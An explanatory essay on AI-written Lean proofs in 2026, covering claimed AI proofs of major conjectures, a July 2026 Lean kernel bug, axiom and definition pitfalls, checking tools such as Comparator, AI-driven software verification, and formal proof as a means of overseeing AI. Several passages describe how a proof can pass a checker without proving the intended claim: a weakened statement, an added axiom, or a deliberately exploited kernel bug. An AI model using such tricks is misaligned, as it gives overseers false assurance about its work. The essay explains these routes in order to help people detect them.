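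Three of the papers have since been retracted because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Proof assistants catch this kind of error, but the retractions are weak evidence that the formalized papers are more reliable. If Lean made no difference, all three retractions would still fall among the papers without code about one time in six. The three may also share a single mistake, which would make the pattern even less surprising.

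The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics until November 2026, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it together with Claude. On November 20 he released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note. He held back a prose version because Claude's attempts ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Alpöge's account suggests that his proof, though it exists only in Lean, does not exactly match what Yang and colleagues predicted, because the main ideas seem to have come before the formal proof. In the passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he describes combining two ideas from a simplified "toy" problem and adapting an argument that mathematicians had used for a related version of the hypothesis. He mentions the Lean work separately, writing that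 he and Claude "also formalized the arguments". Lean may still have checked some pieces along the way.

The counterexample to the invariant subspace problem was probably also found informally and then formalized. The problem asks whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space, other than the zero point, into itself. In December 2026 Anthropic published a counterexample, so the answer is no. The paper is five pages long, and the proof passed a machine check (*5 страниц против столетия исследований*, Antipov, 2026). Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes the release as a paper with a Lean formalization, both credited to an internal Claude model. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument. The order of the work is less certain than for the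 Riemann hypothesis, but a five-page argument with an accompanying formalization looks more like an informal discovery than the output of a search in Lean.

As these cases show, Yang and colleagues were right that checking could become too much work for people. At 100 pages a day, a mathematician would need almost seven years to read 250,000 pages. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the Lean version a day after its release. But the proof didn't have to be discovered in Lean. In 2024, even a well-understood proof was still very hard to formalize, so it made sense to expect AI to need to work formally from the start. Once AI could translate a proof into Lean in days, it could look for one in whatever way worked best and formalize it at the end.

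### Correctness and understanding

In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026), the philosopher James Owen Weatherall and the mathematician Jesse Wolfson argue that formal correctness is neither sufficient nor necessary for a proof to be useful to mathematicians.

To show why it might not be sufficient, Weatherall and Wolfson use a thought experiment from the philosopher Yehuda Rav, who imagines an oracle that can say whether any mathematical statement is true. Mathematicians could have every answer, but they would lose their main reason for developing new methods and concepts, which tend to come out of the search for proofs. Weatherall and Wolfson also question whether it is necessary, pointing to failed proofs that turned out to be exceptionally valuable. They accept that good proofs can generally be formalized, but they think this is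 because logicians designed formal systems to capture the reasoning that mathematicians already used. In their view, it doesn't explain what makes the proofs good.

Many philosophers and mathematicians disagree. The Standard View, as the paper calls it, is that an informal proof justifies a theorem because someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. Jeremy Avigad, a leading defender of this view, adds that qualities such as clarity can help people recognize when a proof can be formalized.

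The dispute matters less for Yang's argument than it may seem, because Weatherall and Wolfson agree that a proof that can't be formalized probably has something wrong with it, and a check on AI requires only that. Their main conclusion about AI is that producing correct proofs does not in itself contribute to mathematics. If they are right, success on Yang's scale of theorem proving would not by itself mean that AI was advancing the subject.

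Formal work can also help people understand a problem. The mathematicians who worked with Tsoukalas and colleagues said that even failed attempts had taught them something. Lean had already checked the finished parts, so they could concentrate on the gaps.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a harder case, because people had good reason to accept it before anyone fully understood it. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein has begun writing a readable account of it with the help of three AI systems. His draft of November 22 is 265 pages long and still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

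## What a machine-checked result does and does not guarantee

When people hear that a proof "was checked in Lean", they usually take it to mean that some claim in ordinary mathematics is true. That conclusion depends on three things:

- the kernel, which has to reject every faulty proof
- the axioms and definitions on which the theorem rests
- the match between the formal statement and what people take it to mean

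A small invented example shows how the match can fail. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose someone asks a model to prove it and gets this back:

```lean
theorem goldbach (n : Nat) (h : Even n) (h2 : n > 2) :
    ∃ p q : Nat, p + q = n :=
  ⟨0, n, Nat.zero_add n⟩
```

The symbol ∃ means "there exist". Lean accepts the proof, and the theorem is true. But the statement doesn't require p and q to be prime, so the theorem is only that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two natural numbers. The proof picks 0 and n and uses the fact that 0 + n = n. The name `goldbach` doesn't affect what Lean checks.

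Mistakes that make a formal statement false are easier to notice than mistakes that make it too weak. The post on Xena about AI-written Lean code includes a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that fails to exclude zero, which makes it false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Any attempt to prove it will fail, and someone may then spot the error. A statement that is too weak is easier to prove than the real one, so the error won't show up as a failed proof.

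### The kernel bug of July 2026

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an apparently complete, AI-assisted Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof even though it was wrong.

A week later, Lean's creator explained what had happened (de Moura, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, 2026). The kernel had failed to check one part of certain complicated type definitions. A program could hide an expression of the wrong type there and get the kernel to accept a proof of "false", which should have no proof. Every statement follows from "false", so the same trick could prove any theorem. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "false" and reported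 it. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released a corrected version the same day.

The bug was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger it, because Lean checks each definition before passing it to the kernel and would have caught the bad expression. Triggering it required a program that sent the definition straight to the kernel. An accidental false proof is therefore unlikely, but a person or a model could still exploit such a bug deliberately.

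The usual protection against kernel bugs is to run the proof through a second checker written by someone else. Kumar's disproof also passed a version of nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean, that was a week out of date. That version still had an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had just fixed, and the disproof exploited both that bug and the kernel's. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

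The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson took this as evidence against relying on second checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. De Moura disagreed, arguing that a false proof now needed two separate bugs to get through. He also had new evidence, since a researcher at OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to help the Lean team find several more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

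By October, Lean came with four additional kernels, as de Moura (2026) reported in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. Under close supervision from the computer scientist Joachim Breitner, Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved that it is consistent, meaning that it never accepts a proof of "false". The proof removes the risk of programming mistakes in con-leche itself, but it assumes that set theory is consistent and that the official Lean kernel checked the proof correctly. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs, so Breitner used AI to produce a second version in Rust, another programming language.

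In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Breitner describes how the Lean community used con-leche in November to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He also writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

### Axioms and definitions

Even a perfect kernel only checks that a theorem follows from its axioms. The example settings for Comparator, a tool for checking untrusted Lean proofs, allow the three that Lean normally uses:

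- Propositional extensionality treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- Quotient soundness lets related objects count as equal, much as a 12-hour clock treats 1 and 13 as the same hour.
- Choice allows a proof to pick an object from any collection that is not empty.

A Lean file can add other axioms. A model could, for instance, add Goldbach's conjecture as an axiom and then use that axiom to prove the conjecture in one line. The command `#print axioms` reveals this by listing every axiom a theorem depends on.

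In his October assessment of Lean's reliability, Hales considers whether its foundations are sound. He cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner on the kind of type theory Lean uses. The paper showed that standard set theory can be translated into this type theory, and that one version of the type theory can be translated back into set theory strengthened with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore imply one in the strengthened set theory, which Hales offers as some reassurance to mathematicians used to set theory.

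Errors in definitions are a more practical concern. People have carefully checked Mathlib's definitions, but many theorems need definitions that Mathlib doesn't yet contain. According to Xena, one Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

The AI company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library called Tau Ceti, including definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that fit none of the list's regular families. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully, and wrote that the best evidence for them was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem, since a wrong definition would probably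 leave a real group off the list and make the theorem false. This kind of evidence is much weaker for a statement like `goldbach`, where a mistake makes the theorem easier to prove.

### Four questions about AI-written Lean code

The post on Xena recommends asking four questions before believing that a Lean repository proves what its authors claim, especially if AI wrote the code:

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?
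2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Only someone who understands both the mathematics and Lean can settle whether the statements match. Compiling the code can also be difficult. The post's author ran out of memory when he tried it with Claude's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He told Anthropic that he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

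Whether a file proves the theorem as stated needs its own check, because the file can change the statement's meaning, for example by redefining one of its terms. Comparator guards against this. A person puts the intended statement in one file, and the AI puts its proof in another. According to its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, Comparator confirms that every definition used in the statement is the same in both files and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. It then runs the proof through the kernel again. This doesn't rule out a kernel bug, and the July bug worked even against Comparator, according to the release note from Lean (2026). Running several up-to-date kernels reduces that risk.

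When the post appeared in November, nobody had systematically run these tests on OpenAI's 722 papers, though the post's author had no reason to think the papers would fail. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports an AI-written website's small self-examination, which addressed the same questions for its own 26 Lean files. Two files no longer compiled under the latest version of Lean. Once those were repaired, six kernels accepted all 26. But thirteen statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved, a kind of error that no kernel can catch.

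### From Euclid to Navier–Stokes

LeanEuclid, Yang's benchmark based on Euclid's *Elements*, shows why faithful translation is difficult. It pairs 173 problems, including all 48 propositions in the first book, with handwritten Lean versions.

Euclid's first proposition shows how to draw an equilateral triangle on a line from A to B. Euclid draws one circle centered on A through B, and another centered on B through A. The point where they cross is the triangle's third corner. Euclid never explains why the circles must cross. A reader sees it in the diagram, but a formal proof needs a rule that guarantees it. LeanEuclid uses a formal system with rules for such facts, and an automated prover fills in the steps that Euclid left to the diagram, so the language model only has to translate what the text states explicitly.

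The benchmark grades a translated theorem by using an automated prover to test whether the translation and the human version imply each other. This would catch the missing primes in `goldbach`, provided the prover could not prove Goldbach's conjecture by itself. The test also needs a correct human version, which a new research paper doesn't have. Yang and colleagues acknowledged in their 2024 position paper that no automatic measure of faithful translation was good enough.

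The problem of measurement remains, though Comparator avoids it by having a person supply the formal statement.

Even when the formal statement is correct, a Lean proof does not show that the original written proof is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, examined OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can "blow up", or stop being smooth. They found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in ordinary language. An AI that gets stuck while translating a flawed argument may find a different one that Lean accepts. The theorem is then proved, if its formal statement is right, but the written proof could still contain a mistake.

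Bastounis and colleagues also proved that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No program can solve even the halting problem in every case. Their result applies to methods that must work for all texts. Mathematicians can still agree on what a particular theorem means, especially if they can ask its author.

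### Code, specification and proof

In software, the specification takes the place of the theorem statement. Yang and his co-authors have proposed that AI generate a program, its specification and a proof that the two agree, all from a request in ordinary language. A proof assistant would check the proof, so the user would only have to read the specification, which is often shorter than the program. The user can't skip the specification as well, because a model that misinterprets the request may make the same mistake in both.

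Verina, a benchmark that Yang helped create in 2025, tests each part of this process on 189 programming tasks in Lean. A specification counts as correct only if it accepts every right output and rejects every wrong one. In the first published results, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, had one attempt at each part. It wrote correct code for 61.4% of the tasks, a correct specification for 51.0%, and a proof for only 3.6%.

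Proofs are less of an obstacle than they were. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and a company called Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. By comparison, people spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel.

The researchers started with existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see if it crashes. They turned each test into a theorem about every input up to a certain size, and Claude wrote the proofs for Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that for any input under 64 megabytes, the test program will finish without a crash, a memory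 error or a failed internal check.

That guarantee has several limits:

- It covers 239 entry points, the places where a test calls a library's code, and not everything the libraries can do.
- It applies to programs compiled for RISC-V, a type of processor that few personal computers use.
- It assumes that the program does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory and runs on a simplified model of Linux.
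- It does not cover hardware faults.

The guarantee also covers only crashes, not whether the output is correct. A library for reading documents could return a blank page every time and still satisfy it. The seL4 proof established much more, that the kernel does what its specification requires, so comparing the two projects does not directly measure how much faster AI has made verification.

Still, the proofs were useful in practice. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzz testing had missed. One was a security flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

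The same project produced an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, for part of the Python language. Claude proved that the interpreter followed a formal description of how Python behaves. To check it against real Python, the researchers also ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 programs where they differed were all known edge cases. The proof could not have revealed those differences, because it compared the interpreter only with the formal description.

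Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions. They work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells this kind of expertise, but the Python example supports their argument. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that people use "formally verified" for many different claims. He is very optimistic about the technology, but the label alone gives him little confidence that a system is correct.

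### Formal proof as a way to oversee AI

Yang's papers are about mathematics and software, and he appears to have made no public statement on AI risk or alignment. Others have applied similar arguments to the oversight of AI. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, starts from the problem that models produce text faster than people can read it. People who have to check every line will fall behind or start to skim. But a theorem can be short even when its proof runs to hundreds of pages. Miranda proposes that people check the statement and Lean check the proof, so that the amount people have to read doesn't grow with the length of the AI's argument.

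This works only if people understand the statement, including its definitions and assumptions. Miranda agrees, and writes that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups has 5,600 lines of essential definitions, which is a lot to check but only about 2% of the 250,000 lines of library code that its file imports.

A larger difficulty is that the proof is about the model's output, not the model itself. A model that has written a correct proof may still mislead its user in the next conversation. To rule that out, someone would have to define honesty formally and then prove that the model meets the definition. Honesty means saying what one believes, but researchers have no agreed way to define what a neural network believes, let alone prove that its answers will always match those beliefs. Miranda is more hopeful and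 sees no reason in principle why feelings, values and relationships could not be formalized. But he doesn't define any of them, and he suspects that working out what people want may have to remain a human job.

Some engineers who know chip design object on practical grounds to relying on proof for AI safety. Chip makers have spent thousands of person-years proving their designs correct, yet they depend on simulation to test complete processors. The desired behavior of an advanced AI system is much harder to specify, so these engineers expect testing to remain the main method. Supporters of formal proof reply that testing is valuable during development but will not be enough once powerful AI systems can search for the flaws that tests missed.

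The reply is strongest for ordinary software whose job engineers can specify, such as the programs that control what an AI system can access. It is a weaker answer to the objection about the AI model itself, because a proof still needs a specification of good behavior.
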